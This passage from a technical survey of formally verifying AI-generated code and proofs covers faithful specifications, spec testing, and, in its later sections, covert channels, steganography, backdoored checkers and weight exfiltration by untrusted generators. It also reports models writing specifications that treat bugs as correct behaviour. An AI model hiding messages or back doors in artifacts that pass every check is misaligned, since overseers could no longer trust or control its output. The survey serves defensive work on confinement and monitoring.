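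Contradictory assumptions make a specification vacuous, which means that it covers no cases. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models translate mathematical steps into Lean. The step was deliberately wrong: "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. A model called Kimina translated the step but made x a natural number. No natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A program's specification is vacuous in the same way if no input can meet its precondition.

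A translation from ordinary language can also change the meaning without creating a contradiction. By a standard theorem, a continuous function f on a non-empty compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum, which means there is an x such that, for every y, f(y) ≤ f(x). *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) swaps the quantifiers, so that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is true of any function, because x can equal y. Lean accepts both versions, and a successful proof doesn't show which one the author meant.

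Finally, the environment model may be wrong. Cook found that the guarantee for verified collision-avoidance software in Amazon's drone programme assumed two aircraft flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, neither of which real aircraft do. A similar problem arises when a language model writes a formal model of existing software, since the proof then covers only that model. Tolmach and Klaus report that a team asked Claude to model etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the paper on etcd's underlying algorithm, which passed every check but reflected little of etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax and about 46 per cent on agreement with the real program.

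### What "checked in Lean" establishes

On Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard advises comparing a theorem's Lean statement with its ordinary one before relying on a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. If someone uses natural numbers and forgets to exclude 0, the Lean statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake does little harm, since a false statement has no valid proof.

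An expert can spot a mistake in two lines of Lean, but some statements depend on far more text. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's main library. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system from the company Axiom has proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. This is reasonable evidence for a deep theorem, because a random error in a definition would probably make the theorem false, but it is poor evidence when the generator can choose an error that leaves the statement provable.

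Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI translations of 227 university-level statements were faithful. Their agent produced valid Lean for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 per cent as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong. Newer models do much better. One of the judges accepted 83 per cent of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 per cent for a single attempt by GPT-5.2.

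Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument it was meant to translate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepting this proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that the original argument was valid. This matters to mathematicians, who want to learn from the argument, but much less to somebody who wants a verified program, because any valid proof of the right statement will do.

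Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a writer defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity makes sense only if n exists, and deciding whether it does, given any such equation, is harder than deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, a problem that no algorithm can solve.

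A careless translation into Lean can hide the difficulty. The equation x₁ + x₂ = n always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so no n fits the definition. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The translation therefore gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

The impossibility result concerns the worst case. A translator could require a separate proof that n exists and stop if it can't find one. Specifications for narrow programs also rarely depend on such questions. The default value is a greater danger in practice, because readers may not know about it.

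People also cannot simply leave the checking to other models. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books had been formalized. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined that book and could not find one formalized statement without a fatal error.

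### Ways to test a specification

Human review can catch all four faults, including missing properties that nobody has thought to test. It is also the only method that draws directly on what people want. But people make mistakes when they write and read formal logic. Sosso and colleagues judged about half of CLEVER's human-written specifications to be wrong. In *VerusEval*, automatic screening flagged 61 of 762 reference specifications as suspicious, and reviewers found likely defects in 36 of them.

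#### Examples to accept and reject

People often find a concrete case easier to judge than a formula. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, and returns −1 if the number is absent. The specification needs four kinds of example.

- Valid inputs that it must accept, such as 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A precondition that requires each number to be larger than the last would wrongly reject this list.
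- Invalid inputs that it must reject, such as 3, 2, 3. A precondition that checks only the list's length would accept it.
- Correct outputs that it must accept, such as −1 when the program looks for 24 in the first list.
- Wrong outputs that it must reject, such as position 3 for the number 20. A postcondition that requires only that 20 be at that position would accept it, although the first 20 is at position 1.

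Agarwal and colleagues had AI agents write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They tested each specification on the site's official test cases and on "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs.

| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
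| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

The examples that a specification should reject made a large difference for GPT-5.3 Codex, whose specifications were often too weak. The model could solve many of the problems it specified incorrectly. Among those with a single correct output for every input, it had attempted 187 as ordinary programming tasks and solved 153. When it judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the examples had shown to be wrong.

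Examples can show that a specification is wrong, but they cannot cover every input. *VerusEval* tested how many errors examples catch by making 943 variants of 395 good specifications, each with one known change. Its examples exposed 81.8 per cent of the changes. They missed all 72 cases in which the postcondition had become stricter, because the examples of correct outputs came from a program that probably met the stricter condition too.

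#### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether a specification distinguishes a correct program from slightly broken ones. A tester makes small changes to a correct program and counts how many of the broken versions, or mutants, the specification rejects. This method mainly catches specifications that are too weak.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or returns −1 if there is none. A common AI-written specification allowed −1 for any list. One mutant, a deliberately altered version of the program, stops its search too early and returns −1 instead of 1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3. The weak specification accepts this wrong answer, which a correct specification would reject.

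#### Theorems about the specification

People can also prove that a specification has no contradictions or gaps. For sorting, they can prove that every list has a sorted permutation, so the specification can always be met. A completeness theorem then shows that the specification determines the whole output, because any two lists that meet it for the same input are equal. Both lists must start with the smallest value, and if we remove that first value from each, the same argument applies to the rest.

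Unlike examples, these theorems cover every input, and a failed proof can reveal an ambiguity in the specification. If the program sorts customers by surname, two customers called Smith could appear in either order, so the completeness theorem fails and people have to decide whether the order matters. But the theorems do not show that the specification is the right one, since a specification that says "always return the empty list" passes both.

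#### Independent formalizations

If two people translate the same request separately, a solver can check whether their specifications are equivalent. *VerusEval* does this by comparing a generated postcondition Q with a reference postcondition Q₀. In the shortest-list example, Q₀ implies Q but Q does not imply Q₀, which shows that Q is too weak. The same check applies to preconditions.

The study applied this comparison, together with examples and a test for vacuity, to 7,081 AI-written specifications whose programs had passed verification. Only 42.3 per cent drew no warning from any of the three. The rest were not necessarily wrong, since more than half of the warnings rested only on a failed attempt to prove equivalence. The examples alone flagged 23.6 per cent, and about 1.5 per cent were vacuous. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 4, were well behind the best available in 2026.

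Without a trusted reference, people could ask a model for many specifications and take the most common one. This fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. For the program with the weak −1 rule, Dai and colleagues asked a model for 30 specifications. Eight had that fault and only five were correct, so this method would have selected a faulty specification.

Their remedy is to make the model write the specification in two artificial languages. An algorithm builds both languages from pieces of the model's earlier attempts, choosing the pieces so that renaming the parts of a formula in one language can't turn it into a formula in the other. The model therefore has to express the idea differently each time, and the method accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On two sets of programming problems, the accepted specifications that allowed all the correct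 outputs rejected 98.6 and 96.2 per cent of mutants, compared with 92.8 and 78.3 per cent for the best rival methods. Disagreement between the two versions can also reveal that the original request was ambiguous.

None of these comparisons will expose a wrong environment model that both versions share. People have to compare that model with the real system.

### Asking the user to confirm

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that ordinary language often has no single correct formal translation. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025), Councilman, Fu and colleagues conclude that only the user can settle what a request means. Their system, Astrogator, expresses the request in a formal language close enough to English for the user to read and confirm.

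Astrogator checks programs in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing other computers. "Copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean copying within the remote computer or between that computer and the controller that manages it. Astrogator's query language makes the user choose, as in "from remote /tmp to controller /backup". It also hides details that a user might get wrong. The user writes "install numpy", and a hand-built knowledge base supplies the package's name on each operating system. A verifier then compares the AI-written program's effects with the query.

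Councilman and colleagues tested Astrogator on 1,260 programs for 21 tasks. It accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs, or 83 per cent, and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones, or 92 per cent. Of the 70 incorrect programs it accepted, 61 would have worked under extra assumptions that were false on the test computers. The full design would ask users to confirm or reject such assumptions, but the experiment skipped this step. The researchers also wrote all the queries themselves, so it is unclear how reliably users would notice a wrong one. The approach suits a specialized language like Ansible, where a few dozen concepts cover most requests, but a general programming language would need far more.

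### When the generator writes the specification too

If the generator writes the specification S as well as the program, the soundness formula still holds, but it guarantees only that the program meets whatever the generator wrote. A hostile generator could write "true", which every program satisfies. Even a non-hostile generator can write a specification that matches a faulty program.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write formal specifications for 903 incorrect C programs from programming contests, each supplied with a description of what the program should do. The models did not know that the programs were wrong. A faithful specification should have made verification fail, but each model wrote one for only about a quarter of the programs. Most of the other specifications were invalid, wrong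 in some other way or too complex to classify. Between 33 and 83 faulty programs per model passed verification. More than half of those passes (27 of 33 for GPT-5.5) came from specifications that described the bug as correct behaviour, and the rest came from specifications that were too weak.

Feedback from the checker can make this worse. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 2 per cent of correct steps and 18 per cent of incorrect steps. If a student multiplied matrices of incompatible sizes, for example, the translation would not compile, and the repair loop silently corrected the mistake. *FaithformBench* found high rates of silent correction in all four models specially trained for translation, and much lower rates in general-purpose models. The loop that helps a model write a correct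 program can therefore damage a specification, because changing the meaning is one way to remove an error message.

One defence is to freeze the specification before the generator starts writing the program, as Philipp's farm does. Another is to have a different model write a second specification from the original request, without seeing the program. Neither defence removes mistakes that both models make.

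A hostile generator could also hide the fault in a definition. Suppose it defines "permutation" correctly for lists of up to a million numbers but treats any two lists as permutations when the input is longer. The main specification still reads "the output is sorted and is a permutation of the input", and ordinary examples and mutants give the right results. But the completeness theorem fails, because both the empty list and the correct answer now satisfy the specification for a long input. Comparing the definition with an independent one would also expose the fault. Proofs about the specification are therefore more useful than many tests when the generator is untrusted.

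### Can a model of the physical world be good enough?

A specification for a drone concerns wind, motors and people, which mathematics cannot describe as exactly as the lists in a specification for a sorting program. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply only to systems of symbols, and that engineers will not get strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world.

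Dickson's main example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software but proved nothing about the landing itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk to software. Self-driving cars, despite enormous investment, do not come with proofs that they will never crash.

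Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating an entire human body for years. In 2022, an advanced simulation of one very simple cell covered 20 minutes. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and when researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

The essay criticizes the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, among others. Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be deliberately conservative instead of exact, allowing everything the real system might do and some things it never will. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature.

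A conservative model is useful only if its bounds are both true and reasonably tight. In the one-variable example described earlier, the machine must stay within |x| ≤ 1, and with the controller in place it follows x' = 0.5x + w. The original proof assumed disturbances of at most 0.1, but the same controller is safe for any disturbance up to 0.5, so engineers could overestimate the disturbance fivefold and still prove the machine safe. If the model allowed disturbances larger than 1, however, no controller could pass, because even one that cancelled the 1.2x term exactly would leave x' = w.

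Dickson also objects that the framework promises a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification may instead limit the probability of harm. Ammann gives the example of a proof that a temperature has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15°C. Such a bound answers the objection about zero failures, but the objection about models remains because the bound is still a theorem about the model.

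Ammann proposes handling model errors with run-time monitoring. A monitor checks whether sensor readings stay within what the model allows and, if they don't, switches to a more cautious backup controller. People can also limit the guarantee to a short period and renew it. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that, for the next few steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety.

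Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests the model. A critic in the discussion of Ammann's reply, who also calls the hope for useful conservative models "risible", is therefore mistaken in saying that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. But monitoring has limits, because a disturbance of 2 would push the machine out of its range in a single step, before any backup could act. The backup also has to work in conditions that the model failed to predict.

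Ammann also answers Hatfield-Dodds's criticism in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

The two sides disagree more about broad threats than about simple machines. Engineers can measure how strongly a motor vibrates and add a margin. Nobody has comparable bounds for the effect of an arbitrary DNA sequence on a human body. One reader of Dickson's essay replies that the proposals include narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Proving this requires specifying the forbidden sequences and modeling the synthesizer, but not simulating the body. For more complex systems, Ammann expects advanced AI to help people build the models in time, while Dickson expects that help to come too late.

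## Can an artifact that passes every check still carry hidden messages or behaviour?

A specification usually accepts many artifacts, and an untrusted generator selects which of them people receive. That choice can carry a message to anyone who knows how to interpret it, even if the artifact is correct and its certificate is valid. It can also determine what the artifact does wherever the specification allows more than one behaviour.

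### Counting the generator's choices

Suppose the checker would accept any of N artifacts. To send k bits, the generator needs a different artifact for each of the 2^k possible messages, so 2^k can't exceed N, and

k ≤ log₂ N.

This limit holds however capable the generator is. The generator can reach it only if the receiver can tell all N artifacts apart and knows which message each one encodes.

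For example, suppose a program contains 20 sums, and the generator may write each one as a + b or b + a. There are then 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to write the same program, so the generator's choice can carry up to 20 hidden bits. The names, comments and layout of a real program can carry far more.

A controller's actions can carry information too. If the specification allows four actions at every step, there are 4^1,000 = 2^2,000 possible sequences of 1,000 steps, so someone watching the controller could receive up to 2,000 bits.

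The 20 bits are in the program's text, so only someone who reads the text can receive them, and they can include only information the generator had when it wrote the program. Anyone who watches the program run can receive the 2,000 bits, which are in its behaviour and may include data the controller read later, such as a password it handled. If the controller reads nothing secret, its behaviour can't reveal more than its text contains. A 100-byte program can pass on at most 800 bits from its generator, however long it runs.

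Information in the text matters most when another AI model reads the program, for instance to maintain it or as training data. (Subliminal learning, described earlier, can transmit traits through training data even when nobody intends it.)

A safety check can leave an agent many permitted actions, and the agent can send messages through its choice among them. The shield for the one-variable machine permits any action u with |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9. If the motor accepts settings in steps of 0.01, the shield allows about 180 of them at each step, all of which keep the machine in its safe range, so the choice can carry up to 7.5 bits. An observer who sees only the machine's position must allow for disturbances of up to 0.1 in either direction, and can tell only nine settings apart with certainty, which is still 3.2 bits per step.

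Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, measured how much performance a controller gives up to send messages through its actions. In a simulated ball-catching game with three possible moves, their controller sent 0.2 bits per step without error, while its average reward fell from 1.66 to 1.5. If the receiver could tolerate one wrong bit in 10,000, the reward was 1.6. At 0.2 bits per step, 1,000 steps carry 200 bits, compared with a limit of 1,585 bits if the controller could choose freely among the three moves at every step. Making the game partly random lowered the rate.

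In one game, a controller that followed the single best policy exactly could send nothing, so the receiver did no better than guessing. But a game may have many equally good sequences of moves, and a controller can send a message through its choice among them. Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, sent complete black-and-white images through an agent's play at Pong and at balancing a pole on a cart, and the agent still scored at or near the maximum. A high score is therefore not evidence that a controller is sending nothing.

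### Confinement and subliminal channels

Computer scientists have studied this problem for half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program and wants it to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. A customer who gets wrong answers has evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson identified three kinds of route by which the data could leak.

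- Storage: the program writes the data to a file that its owner can read later.
- Legitimate channels: the owner must receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".
- Covert channels: the program varies how heavily it loads the computer, and another program measures the effect. Noise slows this channel but doesn't close it, because a suitable code can get the message through as long as the effect isn't zero.

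Lampson proposed confining a program by preventing it from remembering anything between calls and letting it call only programs that are trusted or themselves confined. Under a rule he called masking, the customer should also determine everything the program sends through any channel its owner can observe. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, so that the program could only accept or refuse the job.

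Some of these rules are easy to put into a formal specification. A checker can confirm that a function stores nothing between calls, much as Necula and Lee's checker confirmed that packet filters stayed out of forbidden memory. Listing all the channels is harder, and Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to do it for a system of even moderate complexity.

A hidden channel can exist even when an inspector reads every message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) discusses equipment for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. The monitoring side must be sure that each message is authentic, while the host must be able to decrypt it and confirm that it contains only the expected text. If two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same message, the sender's choice between them carries one extra bit that the host does not see in the decrypted text. Simmons called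 this a subliminal channel. It is the log₂ N limit with N = 2.

Simmons showed that some digital signature schemes allow so many valid signatures for each message that a hidden channel in the choice of signature can carry as much information as the open channel. Detecting the hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the scheme, so looking for suspicious choices is a weak defence against a capable generator. It is better to remove the choices or prove that they can't depend on anything secret.

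### Comparing two runs

Let p be a program's public inputs, s its secret inputs, and O(p, s) everything an observer can see when the program runs. Noninterference is the requirement that

*for every p, s and s′: O(p, s) = O(p, s′).*

Two runs that differ only in their secrets must look the same to an observer. The observer then learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret would have produced the same view.

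An ordinary input-output specification can't require that a program reveal nothing about a secret, because it applies to each run separately. Suppose a program receives a secret bit s and outputs one bit. A program that always outputs 0 reveals nothing about s, and neither does one that always outputs 1. A specification that accepts both programs must allow the output 0 when s = 0 and the output 1 when s = 1, so it also accepts the program that outputs s. Requiring the output to be 0 would exclude this leaking program, but it would also exclude the harmless one that always outputs 1.

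Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, coined the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a program's whole set of runs. Examples include noninterference and a limit on the average response time across all runs.

A step that preserves every ordinary specification can still break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. The possible outputs are the same whatever h is. If a programmer replaces this system with one that always outputs h, the new version does only what the original allowed, but it reveals the secret on every run. CompCert's theorem permits the same kind of step, so it alone doesn't rule out a leak when the source program leaves a choice open.

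A stronger requirement called observational determinism avoids this problem. Under it, any two runs that look the same to the observer at the start must look the same throughout. Narrowing the program's choices can't violate this, because removing runs never creates a new pair that differs.

Ordinary verification tools can check such requirements through self-composition. The verifier treats two copies of the program as one larger program, gives them the same public inputs and possibly different secrets, and looks for an invariant that ensures their visible outputs always match. Schneider's *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* applies this method with tools that engineers already use to verify the high-level designs of industrial systems.

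Strict noninterference is too strong for many useful programs. A tax calculator's answer has to depend on the taxpayer's income, and a password check has to reveal whether the guess was right. People must therefore specify exactly what such a program may reveal. The proof then compares only runs in which that information is the same.

Noninterference also doesn't rule out a message that the generator built into the program, because such a message isn't a secret input. A program with no secret inputs satisfies the definition automatically, even if its outputs contain instructions to another AI system. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) describes interference and deliberate covert flows in ordinary systems as "orthogonal notions" of leakage. A proof that excludes one therefore may not exclude the other.

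### Timing

The proof also depends on what O includes. Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret four-digit PIN and stops at the first wrong digit. It replies only "right" or "wrong", but the time it takes reveals how many digits at the start were correct. An attacker can then find the digits one at a time, with at most 10 guesses each, for a total of at most 40 guesses instead of up to 10,000. The program provably reveals no more than it should if O contains only the reply, but the proof fails if O also contains the time.

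Cryptographers avoid such leaks by writing constant-time code, in which the branches taken and the memory addresses used do not depend on secrets. The running time may still depend on public information, such as the length of a message. *The Last Mile* (2019) describes a way to verify this property. A tool modifies the program to record every branch condition and memory address, and a proof establishes that two runs produce the same record. When the proof succeeds, the tool lists the inputs that had to be equal in both runs, and the user only has to confirm that they are all public.

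Compilers can introduce timing leaks that programmers tried to prevent. *Breaking Bad* (2024) found that compilers had done this to many cryptographic routines written with constant-time techniques. Some compilers added an early exit to a loop to save time, and others replaced bitwise arithmetic with a branch. These changes don't alter a routine's results, so a theorem about results alone doesn't rule them out.

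Verified compilers do better. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs that a slightly modified CompCert and the compiler for Jasmin, a language for cryptographic software, preserve constant-time behaviour. An extension of the Jasmin compiler also overwrites temporary data before a sensitive computation returns. However, *Breaking Bad* notes that compilers with such guarantees lag behind ordinary ones in speed, features and range of supported processors.

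These proofs also rely on a model of the processor. Modern processors often predict which branch a program will take and start executing it early, which can leak information through traces in the cache. Ordinary constant-time proofs don't cover these leaks. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) lays the foundations for carrying proofs of cryptographic security from Jasmin source code to machine-level code, but leaves protection against such leaks to future work.

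An untrusted artifact might also deliberately leak secrets through timing. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) considers a malicious program that encodes a secret in the state of a processor's cache, and a second program that later runs on the same core and reads it. Deliberate leakage is the worst case, so hardware that prevents it also prevents accidental leaks through the same channel. The study excludes leaks between cores or through signals such as power consumption.

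### Behaviour that the specification permits

Philipp's verification farm includes a checker for proofs about clauses, which illustrates how a program with a correct proof could still contain a back door. The checker's specification guarantees only soundness, meaning that if the checker accepts a certificate, the formula is unsatisfiable. Philipp describes two malicious checkers that would meet this specification, though nobody built either one.

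The first would reject valid certificates whenever the input contained a hidden trigger. This would not violate the theorem, because no rejection can. Only 14 worked examples and the benchmarks specify which certificates the checker must accept, and a rare trigger would appear in none of them. Whoever controlled the trigger could, for instance, block only one supplier's software updates.

The second would give correct verdicts but copy its input to an extra output, such as a file or a network connection. The theorem covers only the verdict. The farm's scanner searches for commands that weaken proofs, not for unexpected outputs, so it would not flag the copying.

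A completeness theorem, which would require the checker to accept every certificate that follows the format's rules, would exclude the first back door. If the checker must also reject all other certificates, the input alone determines the verdict, and the generator has no choice left. However, a checker running on a real computer may run out of memory on a very large certificate. If the theorem allows failures on large inputs, a generator could hide the trigger among those inputs.

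Excluding the second back door requires an environment model that includes every file and network connection, and a proof that the checker writes nothing except its verdict. Philipp concludes that only a review of the specification can find such omissions, because an artifact with a back door that the specification permits passes every automatic check.

### Leaving the generator no choice

If a specification allows exactly one output for each input, the output can carry log₂ 1 = 0 bits of hidden message. Sorting a list of numbers has this property, but the earlier example of sorting customers by surname does not. Ten customers called Smith can appear in 3,628,800 orders, which is enough to encode about 21.8 bits. Requiring customers with the same surname to stay in their original order removes this freedom. The previous section's completeness theorems, which prove that a specification determines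 the whole output, therefore also protect against messages hidden in the output, but not against those hidden in the running time or the program's text.

People could try to apply the same idea to the artifact itself by demanding the first acceptable one in some fixed order. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010), Paul Christiano explored this for mathematical proofs. A hostile AI might supply a valid proof that also contains a message meant to manipulate its readers, so the proposal puts a filter between the AI and its users.

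1. A user asks whether the AI system can find a proof of a given length.
2. The AI system sends any proof it finds to the filter, which checks it.
3. After exactly ten minutes, the filter reports only "yes" or "no", so the AI system can't send a message through its timing.
4. The user repeats the question to new AI systems with other lengths until one finds a proof. The user then asks whether there is a proof of that length that begins with 0, and so on until the answers determine every bit.

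This takes about two questions per bit. A more efficient version would need about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion. If every AI system finds a proof whenever it can, the user gets the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, and the systems have no influence over which one that is.

The filter can check a proof, but it can't check that an AI system has honestly failed to find one. paulfchristiano hoped to ensure honesty with rewards and punishments. Commenters objected that the AI systems might coordinate by predicting one another's decisions, even without communicating, and the post now includes a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The scheme's goal, which one commenter summed up as "taking away all degrees of freedom besides correctness", is still useful.

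With a certificate that no earlier proof exists, we would not have to rely on the AI systems' honesty. But nobody knows how to guarantee that such a certificate would be short, and the same is true of certificates that a formula is unsatisfiable.

#### Canonical forms

A more practical approach is to have a trusted program rewrite every artifact in a standard (canonical) form. It can delete comments, rename variables in order of appearance, and standardize the layout and the order of terms in sums. In the earlier example, this reduces all 2^20 program texts to one. The checker should then examine the rewritten program, so that a mistake in the rewriting can't invalidate the guarantee.

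No algorithm can recognize every pair of programs that do the same thing, so converting programs to a canonical form can't remove every choice that could hide a message. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes signals hidden in a text's formatting, wording and meaning. It cites an experiment in which a model learned to signal a loan applicant's nationality by choosing what to include in a summary. Standardizing the wording wouldn't have removed that signal. In a program, the corresponding choice might be which sorting algorithm to use.

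Rewriting works well against hidden messages only when people rewrite every text. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested it on ordinary prose from two small language models, with messages hidden in the choice between synonyms. When they rewrote every text, 103 of 104 messages could not be recovered in full. When they rewrote only the texts flagged by a detector set to give few false alarms, they stopped just one message. With a more sensitive detector they stopped more, but they also altered 35 of 104 innocent texts. Even the best result may overstate the protection, because part of a message can still get through.

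Rewriting prose can lose some of its meaning, which is a reason to use a detector instead. There is less reason to risk relying on a detector for programs, because a rewriting tool can preserve a program's meaning exactly.

#### Building the artifact again

People can also discard the generator's artifact and have an independent, trusted tool build a new one from the specification and a small hint. For the one-variable machine, the hint could be the number k in the controller u = −kx, which keeps the machine in its range if k is from 0.3 to 2.1. If k is given to one decimal place, it has 19 allowed values, so the generator can pass on at most 4.2 bits in total, compared with up to 7.5 bits at every step under the shield.

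This method requires a conventional tool that can do most of the work, which reduces the need for the generator. Difficult tasks may need a long hint.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses a similar comparison to monitor AI models. An attacker who has taken over a server might hide a model's weights in its replies, a little at a time. The weights and the question largely determine what the model should generate, so a verifier can measure how far each reply departs from the expected one. The less deviation the verifier allows, the fewer bits the attacker can hide, which puts an upper limit on the total leak.

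The certificate can also carry a hidden message, and because it is often much longer than the artifact, that message can be longer. If only the checker reads the certificate and people then delete it, only the checker's verdict gets out. But then nobody can check the proof later with different software. People could instead keep the certificate where no other AI model can read it.

### Narrow interfaces and rate limits

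When the specification leaves some choice open, people can limit who observes that choice and how often. A packet filter gives a yes-or-no answer to one application, so it can send that application at most one bit per packet. A filter that handles 1,000 packets a second can still send up to 1,000 bits a second, unless the specification determines which packets it must accept.

Releasing every answer after a fixed delay prevents the timing from carrying information, but users must wait as long as the slowest permitted case takes. Lampson noted that blocking covert channels may also require unnecessary disk accesses to conceal the pattern of real ones. He suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead if the overhead of blocking it is too high.

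A capacity limit works well against the theft of large files, but not when a small amount of information can do great harm. At 1,000 bits a second, copying a terabyte would take about 250 years. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a sender with goals of its own will use a slow channel for the most damaging fact available. One bit can reveal whether a patient has a particular diagnosis, even if the rest of the medical record stays secret.

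According to Schroeder de Witt, a capacity limit bounds the harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- the sender does not choose strategically what to leak;
- the sender and receiver have no shared understanding of which fact to send;
- the remaining capacity is smaller than the information content of the most harmful fact.

The third condition can be very demanding. If one patient in 1,000 has the diagnosis, learning whether a patient has it provides only about 0.011 bits of information on average. A limit of one bit per patient would be almost 90 times too high.

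Schroeder de Witt treats the first condition as easy to meet for ordinary programs, because they have no reason to prefer one fact to another. That assumption isn't safe when the generator is untrusted, because the generator could have designed the program to leak a particular fact, even if the program has no goals of its own.

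## How large a system can be verified?

Most of the programs described so far fit on a few pages, while an operating system or a web browser has millions of lines of code. Whether verification can reach programs of that size depends on four quantities, which grow at different rates:

- the effort of finding a proof, which falls on the generator;
- the length of the proof;
- the time a checker needs to go through it;
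- the human work of reviewing what the checker can't judge, mainly the specification and the environment model.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case. People can review its two-line statement in Lean, but Anthropic's proof is 13 million lines long, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to find the first proof.

### seL4, the human baseline

seL4, a microkernel whose proof was finished in 2009, is the best-known program verified before AI could help. A microkernel is a very small operating-system kernel. It controls memory and passes messages between programs, while file systems and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The proof shows that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification describes, which means it never crashes.

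seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and leaves out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine. It takes up about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 27 for each verified line of C, and would make a stack of paper half a metre high. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and implementation. Some 20 of those went into the proof and the tools and research it needed.

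At that rate, verifying a million-line program would take about 2,700 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to the code. The specification was about 4,900 lines long, almost two-thirds the length of the verified C.

### Dividing the work with contracts

Nobody can keep a 200,000-line proof in their head, so people have to prove the parts of a program separately. They usually give each function a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. A function's proof may use the contracts of the functions it calls, but not their code.

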